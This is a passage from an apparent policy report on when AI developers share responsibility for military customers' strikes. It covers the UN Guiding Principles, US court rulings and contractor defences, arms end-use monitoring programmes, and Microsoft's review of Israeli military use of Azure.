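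These features work before a strike, and would help explain one afterwards only if Maven stores each warning, when it appeared, which model version produced it and what the officer did next. With those records, an investigator could tell an officer who ignored a warning from one who never received it. Without them, the new checks could make attribution harder, because officers may take the absence of a warning as approval, and a log will not record that absence unless someone designs it to.

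## When does a supplier share responsibility for what its customer did?

Even a log showing that an analyst had asked Claude about the school in Minab would not settle whether Anthropic shared responsibility for the strike. Under the main international standard on business and human rights, a company can owe something to people harmed through its product even if it did nothing wrong, but in a US court the same people would probably lose before anyone examined the evidence.

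### Three relations to harm

The 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding, but a growing number of technology companies cite them in their policies. The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm.

| Relation | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own acts or omissions do the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and help put it right |
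| Contributing | The company's acts or omissions help someone else do the harm | Stop its contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help put it right |
| Directly linked | The company didn't contribute, but a business relationship connects its product to the harm | Try to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy itself |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm. A company can have a "business relationship" with a government body, or with a firm further along the value chain with which it has no contract. Anthropic therefore had a business relationship with the units that used Maven, although only Palantir had dealt with them.

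Military suppliers will rarely cause harm in this sense, because someone else fires the weapon. For them, the important distinction is between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it, which the Principles don't define precisely. Ruggie (2016), the Harvard professor who wrote the Principles, explained in a letter that each relation carries a different responsibility. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a business consultancy's guide to generative AI, counts a company as contributing if it "facilitated, enabled, incentivized" the harm. This test is broad, since almost any useful tool enables what people do with it. In 2017 the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo were still proposing *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked*.

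Ruggie gave a more useful answer in a 2017 debate about banks, describing a continuum between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. Where a company falls on it depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its response was. The UN human rights office advised in the same debate that a bank linked to an abuse could end up contributing to it if the bank went long enough without taking reasonable steps.

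### What the UN has told technology and arms companies

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) runs B-Tech, a project on technology companies. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says a technology company should examine and change its own practices and also try to influence its business partners. In 2023 B-Tech published papers applying the Principles to foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train.

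The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. But it deals with organisations that buy AI, and mostly with systems built for one task, so it gives little help to the developer of a general model. The report also criticises the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject, for exempting national security and defence.

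The same experts' 2022 note, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, is more directly relevant. It defines the sector to include cloud services and software that people may use with weapons, as well as technical assistance and training. By this definition, a developer whose model runs inside Maven belongs to the arms sector.

In the note, the experts advise these companies to carry out human rights due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing and accounting for harm, "regardless of export licence decisions by States". They reason that governments have their own interests in approving sales. Governments depend on arms companies to equip their forces, want the jobs those companies provide, and use arms sales to maintain alliances.

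This reasoning should apply at least as strongly when a company sells to its own country's military. A foreign sale normally needs a licence from an official who won't be using the product. A domestic sale needs no such licence, and in the United States the Pentagon is both the buyer and the main judge of its own conduct.

### Three kinds of supplier

Anthropic's position in Maven is the obvious example of a general model sold through an integrator. If Claude wrote a summary that fed into an unlawful strike, the harm would be directly linked to Anthropic's product. If nobody used Claude on that site, it's hard to see a link, even though Claude was available in the same software. Establishing the link therefore depends on logs that the developer usually can't read.

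Many technology companies sell through other firms and often lack a full view of who buys their products and why. CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* describes a guide for these companies, funded by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It starts from the premise that they need the firms they sell through to deal with human rights risks too. This works only if those firms are willing to ask important customers awkward questions.

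A developer in this position could still contribute to harm through its own choices. Suppose its tests showed that the model often leaves out doubts when it summarises intelligence reports, and the developer sold the model for that job without a warning. The developer would have made harm more likely, even though the integrator and the military made their own decisions.

Customising a model for the end user shows that the developer knew who would use it and roughly for what. Claude Gov fits this description, at least in part, because Anthropic built it for government customers. But most of these changes serve lawful work, for example by letting an analyst read about explosives without the model refusing.

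A developer's responsibility depends on whether a particular change made the harm more likely and whether the developer could have foreseen that. Suppose officers complain that the model's summaries contain too many caveats, and the developer trains it to leave them out. If one of those caveats would have mentioned a school, the developer has probably contributed to the strike. Training the model to point out old records would have customised it just as much, but made the strike less likely.

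**Engineers embedded with the unit.** OpenAI's contract lets its engineers work at combatant commands. An engineer who helps build a process for ranking targets gives the kind of technical assistance the Working Group had in mind, and may see problems that nobody at headquarters could see. If that process contributes to an unlawful strike, the developer would have great difficulty arguing that it was merely linked to the strike. The developer could even have caused the harm if the engineer's mistake was enough to produce it alone, though this is unlikely when officers approve each strike.

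It is less clear what the company knows when its engineer knows about a strike but would commit a crime by telling their manager. A fair reading of "should have known" would consider whether the company had set up a cleared team for the engineer to report to.

### Aiding and abetting in US courts

To win damages from a supplier, a plaintiff usually has to show that the supplier aided and abetted the customer's wrong. The Supreme Court explained what that requires in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and a victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives it substantial assistance.

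The family had to show that:

1. someone the companies helped committed a wrongful act that caused the injury;
2. the companies were generally aware of their role in an illegal activity;
3. they knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that gives a lot of help may be liable with less knowledge, and one that knows more may be liable for giving less help. The underlying issue was whether the companies had taken a conscious and culpable part in the attack, and the justices unanimously held that they had not. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but they gave it the same service as more than a billion other people, and failing to remove it was not enough to make them liable. The Court left open the possibility of liability when a supplier provides an ordinary service in an unusual way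 or sells something exceptionally dangerous.

Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) is closer to an AI developer's situation because the defendants sold through intermediaries. They were US gun makers that sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, some honest and some not. Mexico sued them over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided dealers who knowingly made illegal sales.

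The Court unanimously ruled for the makers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and a company doesn't aid its dealers' crimes by failing to police the dealers more strictly. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells to Palantir and never asks about individual operations is in a strong legal position.

In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept selling one small-town doctor far more morphine than any practice could need. The company had a specific customer, clear warning signs and an interest in continued sales. A developer that received good evidence of repeated unlawful strikes by one unit, and then adapted its model to help that unit work faster, would look more like the drug company than like Twitter.

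### What Cisco v. Doe decided

The case most similar to that of a customised AI model ended on 23 June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has persecuted since 1999, sued the network equipment company Cisco for helping the Chinese authorities find them. The U.S. Supreme Court took their allegations as true in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) because there had been no trial.

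Cisco allegedly won contracts for China's national surveillance system, Golden Shield, by promising to tailor it to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers, working from the United States, allegedly built tools that identified individual members by their internet activity, and maintained and expanded the system for years. The plaintiffs say Chinese officials used the information while trying to force them to give up their beliefs.

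The plaintiffs sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts for violations of international law. They lost for a reason unrelated to how closely Cisco was involved. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that only Congress can create new rights to sue for such violations. People who cannot sue over a violation therefore cannot sue a company for aiding it. The Court left open suits over the three offences that lawyers recognised in the 18th century, including piracy.

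One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court rejected that claim 8–1 because the law covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture and doesn't mention helpers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only justice who would have allowed the claim, also wrote the three-justice dissent on the older statute. She described a company that "knowingly designed and intentionally built" a surveillance system for persecution.

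The ruling doesn't clear Cisco, because the majority never considered whether it had aided torture. But it removes what the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance called a significant litigation risk for multinational companies. These suits rarely reached a judgment, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that many ended in large settlements.

The decision matters most to an AI developer when a foreign government uses its model. The Torture Victim Protection Act covers only people acting with a foreign nation's authority, so it was never much use against a company supplying US forces. Victims can still try to sue under other laws, such as the terrorism statute from the Twitter case or state negligence law, or in the courts of other countries.

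International criminal law can also make a supplier liable for aiding a crime, though the test is disputed. The commentary to the United Nations Principles concludes from past judgments that aiding a crime means knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and requires that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Few AI developers would meet that test, but many more could meet the knowledge test if they learned of a crime and kept helping.

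### Defences for suppliers to the US military

Even a victim with a valid claim may run into one of several defences that protect the government's contractors.

The oldest defence comes from Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction (1940) and shields a contractor for work the government lawfully authorised and directed. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, the justices unanimously held in GEO Group v. Menocal that a contractor that loses this argument before trial can't appeal until the case ends. It may therefore have to hand over documents and go through a trial first.

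Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) protects the makers of military equipment from claims about its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. This test fits language models badly because, although the Pentagon tests and approves each version, nobody has written a specification for how a model should summarise an intelligence file. The warning requirement also gives developers a legal reason to tell the Pentagon about weaknesses they find in their models.

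The defence most likely to apply to a strike comes from the US law that allows suits against the federal government, which excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Courts have extended this exclusion to contractors. In 1988 a US warship, the Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected all the claims. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to the people it directs force against, and that letting them sue the manufacturers would indirectly create one.

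Koohi closely resembles the claim a family from Minab might bring against an AI company. The appeals court that decided Koohi also covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters.

The protection may be even stronger when a developer's engineers are embedded with the military. In Saleh v. Titan (2009), a lawsuit over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the appeals court in Washington barred claims against contractors whose staff worked within combat operations under military command. So embedding engineers, which brings a developer closest to contributing to harm under the UN Principles, may also give it the best protection in court.

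The protection has limits. In 2024, in a separate case over Abu Ghraib, a Virginia jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay three Iraqi men $42 million. CACI appealed, and in July 2026 it filed a brief that relies on the Cisco decision. The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), an advocacy group that represents the men, has published the brief. The men sued under the Alien Tort Statute, so the Cisco decision gives CACI a serious argument.

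The government can also stop a case by refusing to release secrets. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, because continuing the suit would risk revealing state secrets. A suit over a targeting model would also need secret evidence.

### The EU directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes part of the Guiding Principles binding on large companies. In February 2026, before the directive had applied to any company, the EU narrowed it through an amendment known as Omnibus I. According to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, it now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. Member states have until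 26 July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply a year later. Google's EU revenue is far above the threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic may pass it by then.

Even a company the directive covers will have few duties concerning how its customers behave. The 2024 text limits a company's downstream duties to firms that distribute, transport or store products on its behalf, so those duties don't extend to what the end user does with a product. The text also excludes the distribution of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, once a government has authorised their export. According to the UN experts' note, however, a licence never replaces a company's own checks.

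Omnibus I also weakened the duties that remain. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), a company first looks for harm using only information that is "already reasonably available", which may be very little for a developer without access to logs. The final text removes the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort. A company can still suspend the relationship, and no longer has to consult the people affected before it decides.

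### Do states alone answer for military decisions?

The Pentagon holds that it decides, within the law, how to use what it buys, and Amodei accepts that private companies don't make military decisions. There are good reasons for this. Voters can remove a government, and its officers have secret information that a software company lacks. A commander who has to weigh civilian deaths against a military aim can't make that decision jointly with suppliers. The United Nations Principles partly support this position by warning companies not to undermine a state's ability to meet its own human rights obligations.

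The claim that states answer for lawful decisions is weaker after an operation, when people dispute whether it was lawful. It doesn't help with Minab, where a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a war crime took place. It also assumes that the state will answer. US law prevents most foreign victims of a strike from suing the government, and Koohi extends that protection to its suppliers. If only the state is responsible and victims can't sue it, they have to rely on an investigation by the military that attacked them.

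The US government has also taken a different view when the customer is another government. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights pointed out that the State Department has written guidelines for companies that export surveillance technology, in addition to US export controls. The department would be unlikely to have written the guidelines if it thought only the buyer was responsible.

A developer can leave every targeting decision to the military, as the Pentagon reasonably argues it should, and still have a duty afterwards to examine honestly what its model did. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned in *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) that threatening to cut off a company over the limits it sets teaches the industry that "responsibility is a liability".

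### Does a supplier that knows and continues share the wrong?

Human rights groups say that a supplier does share responsibility for what its customer did. Global Rights Compliance (2025), writing about gun makers, argues that companies can't use state export controls to avoid responsibility. The UN human rights office's advice to banks partly supports this view, because under it a company that knows about an abuse and does nothing moves closer to contributing to it.

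A supplier's responsibility depends largely on what it knows. If it knows that a particular unit keeps hitting protected sites with the help of a particular product, it could do something about it. US courts rightly reject the idea that general knowledge of unlawful killings is enough. Almost every army that fights for long enough kills civilians unlawfully at some point, so that standard would make every military supplier responsible for its customers' unlawful killings.

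A developer that learns in June that its model contributed to a strike in February can't have knowingly helped with that strike, so its responsibility is for what happens next. Continuing to supply the model may be entirely reasonable if the military has found and fixed the mistake, but it is less reasonable if the military denies the strike or refuses to investigate.

If knowledge brings responsibility, a company can protect itself by not finding out. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a company believes that something is very probably true and takes active steps to avoid confirming it, so simply not asking probably doesn't count. Ruggie's "should have known" standard covers more cases, because a company that skipped its due diligence can't use its ignorance as an excuse. But the standard helps only as far as a developer can do due diligence, and on a classified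 network it may be able to do very little.

### Is a general-purpose tool too remote?

Developers can argue that a language model is like a spreadsheet, whose maker nobody blames for a bombing. The Twitter and Smith & Wesson rulings support the legal side of this argument. When a general model is sold through an integrator and there is no sign of a particular abuse, the argument is convincing that the developer isn't liable and didn't contribute to the harm. The developer may still have duties, because under the Principles a company can be directly linked to harm without having contributed to it.

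The argument weakens the more closely the model is tied to the operation. Spreadsheet makers don't usually train a special version for intelligence agencies or send engineers to a combatant command. A model also supplies some of the judgement, such as which facts in a file are worth repeating, and its developer shaped that judgement during training.

Knowing that a tool is general-purpose doesn't help much in judging how much it mattered in a given case. An analyst can use an ordinary model to write the summary that decides whether a building goes on a target list, and a customised military model to correct the spelling in a memo. A developer that argues it was too remote from an operation to share responsibility is therefore making a factual claim about the operation, and in most classified cases it lacks the information to support that claim.

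## How do arms exporters check what becomes of the weapons they sell?

Governments that sell weapons abroad face a problem similar to the AI developer's, because they can't see what happens to the weapons after delivery. The United States has used end-use monitoring for decades, checking after a sale that the buyer uses, stores and transfers the goods only as agreed.

The US Arms Export Control Act requires the president to run a monitoring programme for weapons exported under it. The buyer promises to use them only for agreed purposes, which by default include internal security and legitimate self-defence. It also promises not to transfer them to anyone else without American consent, and to guard them about as well as US forces would. The buyer must also let US representatives observe how it uses the weapons, according to *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, a page from the Defense Security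 Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that manages arms sales.

The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks on weapons sold by companies, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme checks on those sold by the US government itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

### Blue Lantern

The State Department has run Blue Lantern, an end-use monitoring programme, since 1990, according to FAS, a US research group. The programme covers technical data and services as well as hardware (Code of Federal Regulations, *End-use monitoring*).

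A check usually starts with a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar buyer or something odd about the shipment. Officials also compare the names on each application with a watch list. In fiscal 2025 the list held about 295,000 entries, and officials reviewed 173,514 matches, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The department then cables questions to the US embassy in the buyer's country. Embassy staff write to the host government or the company, visit if they can, and cable back what they learned. Officials in Washington close the case as favourable or unfavourable. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 2023 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the points at which a check can take place:

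1. **Before licensing.** Officials confirm that the buyer is who it claims to be, that it really ordered the goods, and that the details match the application.
2. **Before shipment.** If new information raises doubts about a sale the department has already approved, officials can check again. They rarely do.
3. **After delivery.** Officials find out whether the parties named on the licence received the goods and are using them as the licence allows.

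If a check before licensing is unfavourable, the department can refuse the licence or add conditions. If a later check is unfavourable, it can suspend or revoke the licence, add the buyer to the watch list, or pass the case to criminal investigators.

In fiscal 2021 the department started checks on 281 of 19,125 licences and applications, or about 1 in 70. The table shows results from its annual reports for four recent years, as reported by GAO for 2021, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter for 2022, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg for the other two.

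| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Unfavourable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | More than 350 | About 95 | 27% |

Officials pick cases that already look suspicious, so these shares don't mean that a third of American arms exports go astray. An unfavourable result usually doesn't mean that someone stole or resold a weapon. In fiscal 2022 officials documented no diversion and three unauthorised transfers, and in fiscal 2024 they found four.

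The most common reason for an unfavourable result in fiscal 2025 was that a foreign party refused to cooperate. This happened in 55 cases, more than half of the unfavourable ones, compared with 32 the year before. Officials also recorded 29 cases of unreliable parties or damaging information, and 20 in which they couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. None of the leading reasons listed concerns what the buyer did with a weapon in battle.

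### Golden Sentry

US military staff posted to the buyer's country do most of the work for Golden Sentry. For ordinary equipment, they must make at least one routine check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. GAO describes one officer who noticed markings on US-supplied vehicles that suggested the buyer had passed them to a unit without American approval.

More sensitive items, such as night vision devices and some missiles, get enhanced monitoring. Once a year, staff inspect the storage site and count the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if he found a broken one, examined the missile for tampering. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, the chapter of the Pentagon's manual that governs the programme, also requires staff to verify that the buyer gives timely notice when it fires one of these missiles,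 including in combat.

DSCA also sends its own teams. It publishes a two-year schedule of visits and confirms 90 days ahead which items it wants to see. The notice helps the host but gives a careless buyer three months to fix problems. If intelligence or another source suggests a breach, DSCA's director can order a focused check on particular weapons, which staff carry out as quickly as travel rules allow.

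War makes these checks harder. US staff must count every weapon that needs enhanced monitoring before it enters an area that the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) has declared hostile. After that, DSCA may let the buyer count its own stock and send in the records, for example from barcode scanners. The checks therefore rely most on the buyer's own reports when the buyer is fighting.

More staff and checks can make up for some of this. In Ukraine, early Pentagon reviews found gaps in the tracking of sensitive items, and later ones found marked improvement after the United States added both, according to The Intercept (2025).

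### What happens when someone reports a violation

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (September 2025) traced how the US government handles suspected violations. DSCA's tracker listed 158 incidents in February 2025, most of which had reached the State Department since 2019. The department is responsible for investigating them and telling Congress.

US staff abroad detected many of the incidents. Buyers reported 15, including lost items and storage problems, and officials learned of 12 from news reports or social media. No army is publicly known to have told an AI developer about a disputed use of its model. But arms buyers have promised to report incidents, and they probably expect someone to notice a missing item at the next count.

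The investigations were often slow or poorly documented. The tracker listed 158 incidents, 105 closed and 53 open, and 23 of the open cases had been with the State Department for more than three years. For 76 incidents, it had no information on the progress or findings of any investigation. GAO asked about 12 incidents in detail, and officials could document their findings or actions for only two. Meanwhile, the US government approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved.

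In one case, an adversary had obtained US equipment that included an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he hadn't investigated. In another, a US military vehicle had allegedly gone to a terrorist organisation. Five years later, the official in charge couldn't remember the report.

The State Department told Congress about three violations between January 2019 and February 2025, two in writing and one in an informal briefing. The law requires it to report promptly when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials usually waited until they had confirmed one. They also couldn't confirm that Congress had heard about five other transfers that appeared unauthorised.

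GAO traced the failures mostly to missing instructions. The Pentagon's manual requires staff to report every potential violation at once, but the State Department had never defined which ones to report to it, so staff used their own judgement. Some worked with the buyer to fix a faulty lock instead of reporting it, and a Pentagon official said staff might not report badly stored night vision devices, to avoid harming relations. Seventeen incidents reached the State Department more than a month after they reached DSCA. The department had no required steps or deadlines for investigations, and its manual didn't assign them to any office. The officials who investigated said they had too many other duties.

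GAO recommended that the department:

- define which incidents count and how soon staff must report them;
- set steps and deadlines for investigations;
- assign the job to a named office;
- record the status and findings of each case;
- share them with the Pentagon and other agencies;
- write down how it decides what to tell Congress.

The department agreed to all six.

A missing record doesn't prove that nobody investigated. GAO also chose its 12 cases to show variety, so they aren't a representative sample. But the counts from the whole tracker don't depend on which cases GAO chose, and if a department can't find its own conclusions, it can't use them when the same buyer asks for more weapons.

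### The audit in Israel

The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published a partly redacted *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). According to Noury's (2025) summary in Defense News, by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the items in Israel that needed enhanced monitoring, its closest level of tracking. Even before the Gaza war, it had records for only 69 percent.

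Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials also couldn't track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the material. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions, and found that US Central Command and DSCA had not supervised the programme adequately. Central Command agreed to arrange an inspection of the responsible US office in Israel during fiscal 2026.

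Incomplete records don't show that Israel misused anything, and the inspector general's stated worry was that adversaries might get hold of sensitive technology.

### Do the checks look for harm to civilians?

Arms exporters mostly don't check what becomes of the weapons they sell. A buyer can break its promises by using a weapon for the wrong purpose, transferring it, or failing to secure it. The checks are much better at finding bad storage and missing items than misuse, since an inspector who counts missiles can tell that one is gone but not what it hit. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to catch weapons being used for the wrong purpose. Two years later, officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of the problem.

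In May 2026 the Pentagon tightened its rules on which weapons need enhanced monitoring. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) lists secret technology, built-in encryption and the risk of diversion as criteria. The risk to civilians counts only if a weapon falls into someone else's hands, not if the buyer uses it against civilians.

The manual makes a partial exception for white phosphorus and cluster munitions. US staff should know how the buyer is using these in its operations and must report any sign that it is breaking the terms of the sale.

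The State Department has had a separate process for civilian harm since 2023. When it receives a report that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons, officials first establish whether a US weapon was involved. They then consider the policy consequences, including whether the buyer broke its agreement, and decide what to report and how to respond. The first stage is attribution, much like establishing whether a model was used in an operation. The process has an owner and written guidance, which GAO found missing from the handling of ordinary violations.

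Even a proper investigation can fail if the original terms were vague. In one of GAO's 12 cases, DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided this wasn't a violation because the sale documents hadn't clearly defined the limits on its use. Shoker criticises AI companies' military policies for the same weakness, saying their wording leaves too much room for interpretation.

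Switzerland and Germany also check weapons after delivery, on a much smaller scale. Switzerland started after hand grenades it had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria in 2012. Germany made its first visits in 2017. In both systems, the buyer agrees before the sale to allow inspections, and inspectors later compare the weapons with the delivery list. This is a good way to discover that a rifle has been passed on, but, like an American inventory, it doesn't show whom a soldier shot with it.

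### What the selling company must do

Companies that export goods have their own duties, under the State Department's rules for arms and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations for most other goods with possible military uses.

Under the Commerce rules, a company knows about something if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, this standard dates to 1996, and US anti-bribery law has applied the same idea since 1988 to bribes that companies pay through third-party agents. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the export rules, proposed a "reasonable person" test that would have made knowledge easier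 to prove, but the older wording remained.

The bureau's guidance for exporters lists red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss what the product is for, or who orders something that doesn't suit its business. If there are no red flags, the exporter can normally rely on what the customer says. If it notices one, it has to ask questions and should hold back the sale until it has a good answer. The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by discouraging customers from sharing inconvenient information.

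Another rule bars a company from selling, financing or servicing an item when it knows that someone has broken the export rules in connection with that item, or is about to. A supplier that learns of an illegal transfer therefore can't continue maintenance as before. The statements a company made to the government to get its licence also remain in force after the sale. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the company to notify the bureau in writing if any important fact changes.

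It can be hard to decide whether a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. In a post on charges against a firm called Amplifier Research, the Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule on violations settles this. The bureau does warn in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. GW Thompson Law questions whether a tip from an outsider, which the company may never have read, should be enough to show that the company knew. AI developers would face the first problem when cleared engineers can't tell their managers what they saw, and the second when press reports rely on anonymous officials.

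The State Department encourages arms exporters to disclose their own violations and can order them to do so. A company that comes forward early can expect a lighter penalty. If the department brings charges and the company doesn't settle, the case goes to a judge, and the department can fine the company or ban it from exporting. Companies generally prefer to settle because a hearing brings bad publicity.

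Under the Commerce standard, a developer that read a detailed report about its model and told its staff not to ask the cloud host would come close to wilful avoidance. But the standard concerns breaches of export rules, so an army could hit a school with a properly licensed missile without the manufacturer having anything to disclose.

### What carries over to AI models

| | Exported weapons | AI models |
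|---|---|---|
| Identity | A serial number on each item | The same fingerprint on every copy of a version |
| Making another | Needs a factory | Needs access to the file |
| Main check | Visiting and counting | Reading usage records, if someone keeps and shares them |
| What it shows best | Whether the item is still there | Who used the model, when and how much |
| Who checks | The seller's government | Often nobody outside the end user's government |
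| If the user refuses | Possible loss of licences and future sales | Usually nothing |

Counting works for weapons because the buyer can't easily make more of them. If the United States sells 100 missile launchers and an inspector finds 100 with the right serial numbers, the buyer hasn't passed any on. If a developer finds one authorised copy of its model on a server, there could still be another elsewhere, so inspectors would have to examine how the operator protects the file and who has had access to it. That is possible for a closed model on a few secure servers, but pointless for an open-weight model that anyone can download.

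A model has no serial number, but it could in principle be easier to monitor than a weapon. Software can record every request, while a rifle keeps no record of where a soldier fired it.

Most of Golden Sentry's checks have an equivalent for AI models. For the quarterly check, the end user could list which units have accounts and how much they use the model. For the annual inventory, an auditor could compare a signed log with the computing time the machines used. Arms buyers give notice when they fire certain missiles, and an end user could give notice when staff use a model for an agreed category of work, such as preparing target lists. After a suspected breach, the focused check could be to rerun the model on the original documents. Before delivery, arms buyers promise to allow access for checks, and a developer's contract could include the same promise.

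Automatic records would also hold up better in wartime. The Pentagon lost track of munitions in Israel partly because staff couldn't count them before they were deployed, but nobody has to travel to keep an automatic log. Someone still has to read it, though, and better records alone wouldn't fix a system in which nobody has a clear duty to act on them. The State Department had the serial number of a missile in enemy hands and still didn't investigate.

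Technical help is harder to track than hardware. In 2023, GAO found that the State Department couldn't readily identify violations involving military services such as training. A model that runs on a server, with the developer's engineers helping people use it, is probably closer to a service than to hardware, so its use may be similarly hard to track.

The larger difference is that the end user of an American model is often an American agency, while Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry check foreign recipients. The United States can inspect a foreign buyer because the buyer wants the next shipment and has agreed to inspections to get it. The Pentagon itself runs Golden Sentry. A developer that tried to inspect the Pentagon would lack the necessary clearances, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it might also lose its contract.

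There is a good argument that an AI developer shouldn't try to check how an army used its model, because few people would want a software company auditing an army. But the government already has auditors who can read secret files. The inspector general published a redacted account of monitoring in Israel, and GAO prepared a public version of its sensitive 2022 study of military services. After a contested operation, either could examine the logs and report whether anyone had used a model, and for what kind of task, without revealing the prompts. GAO would be more independent, since it works for Congress and the inspector general is part of the department under review.

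Auditors are slow, though. GAO spent 14 months on its study of arms violations, and the public learned in December 2025 how poor the records in Israel had been in November 2024. Someone would have to preserve a model's logs long before an audit began. GAO also can't order an agency to act on its recommendations.

Renting out a general-purpose model through a commercial cloud doesn't normally require an arms licence, so Blue Lantern probably wouldn't have covered the Israeli military's use of OpenAI's models on Azure. Congress could extend the checks to foreign militaries that rent American models, but it would be relying on a government that approved $46 billion in new weapons for buyers under investigation. Governments have some reason not to look too closely at allies they want to keep, as developers do with customers.

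## What have cloud and surveillance companies done when accused?

Arms exporters can send someone to count a customer's missiles, but when a newspaper or human rights group accuses a cloud or surveillance company of helping with abuses, usually nobody inspects the customer. The company decides for itself whether to investigate, which records to read and how much to publish. Microsoft has done this more publicly than any other company. Its position was much like an AI developer's, because it sold computing and AI services, including OpenAI's models, to a military whose work it couldn't watch.

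### Microsoft's first review

After the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI had surged during the war in Gaza, Microsoft carried out a review and published its findings on 15 May. Microsoft (2025) said its own staff and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. It said they had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

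Microsoft said in the same statement that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's work on other companies' clouds. The reviewers therefore had little chance of finding the evidence they were looking for. If an analyst used Azure to translate an intercepted call and then picked a target from the translation, they probably did so on a military computer, and Microsoft would have had only a billing record of the translation. The phrase "no evidence" was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that no harm had occurred.

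Microsoft briefly knew more in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages, outside its normal contracts. It approved some requests and refused others, so someone at the company must have known roughly what each request was for.

### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft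 documents.

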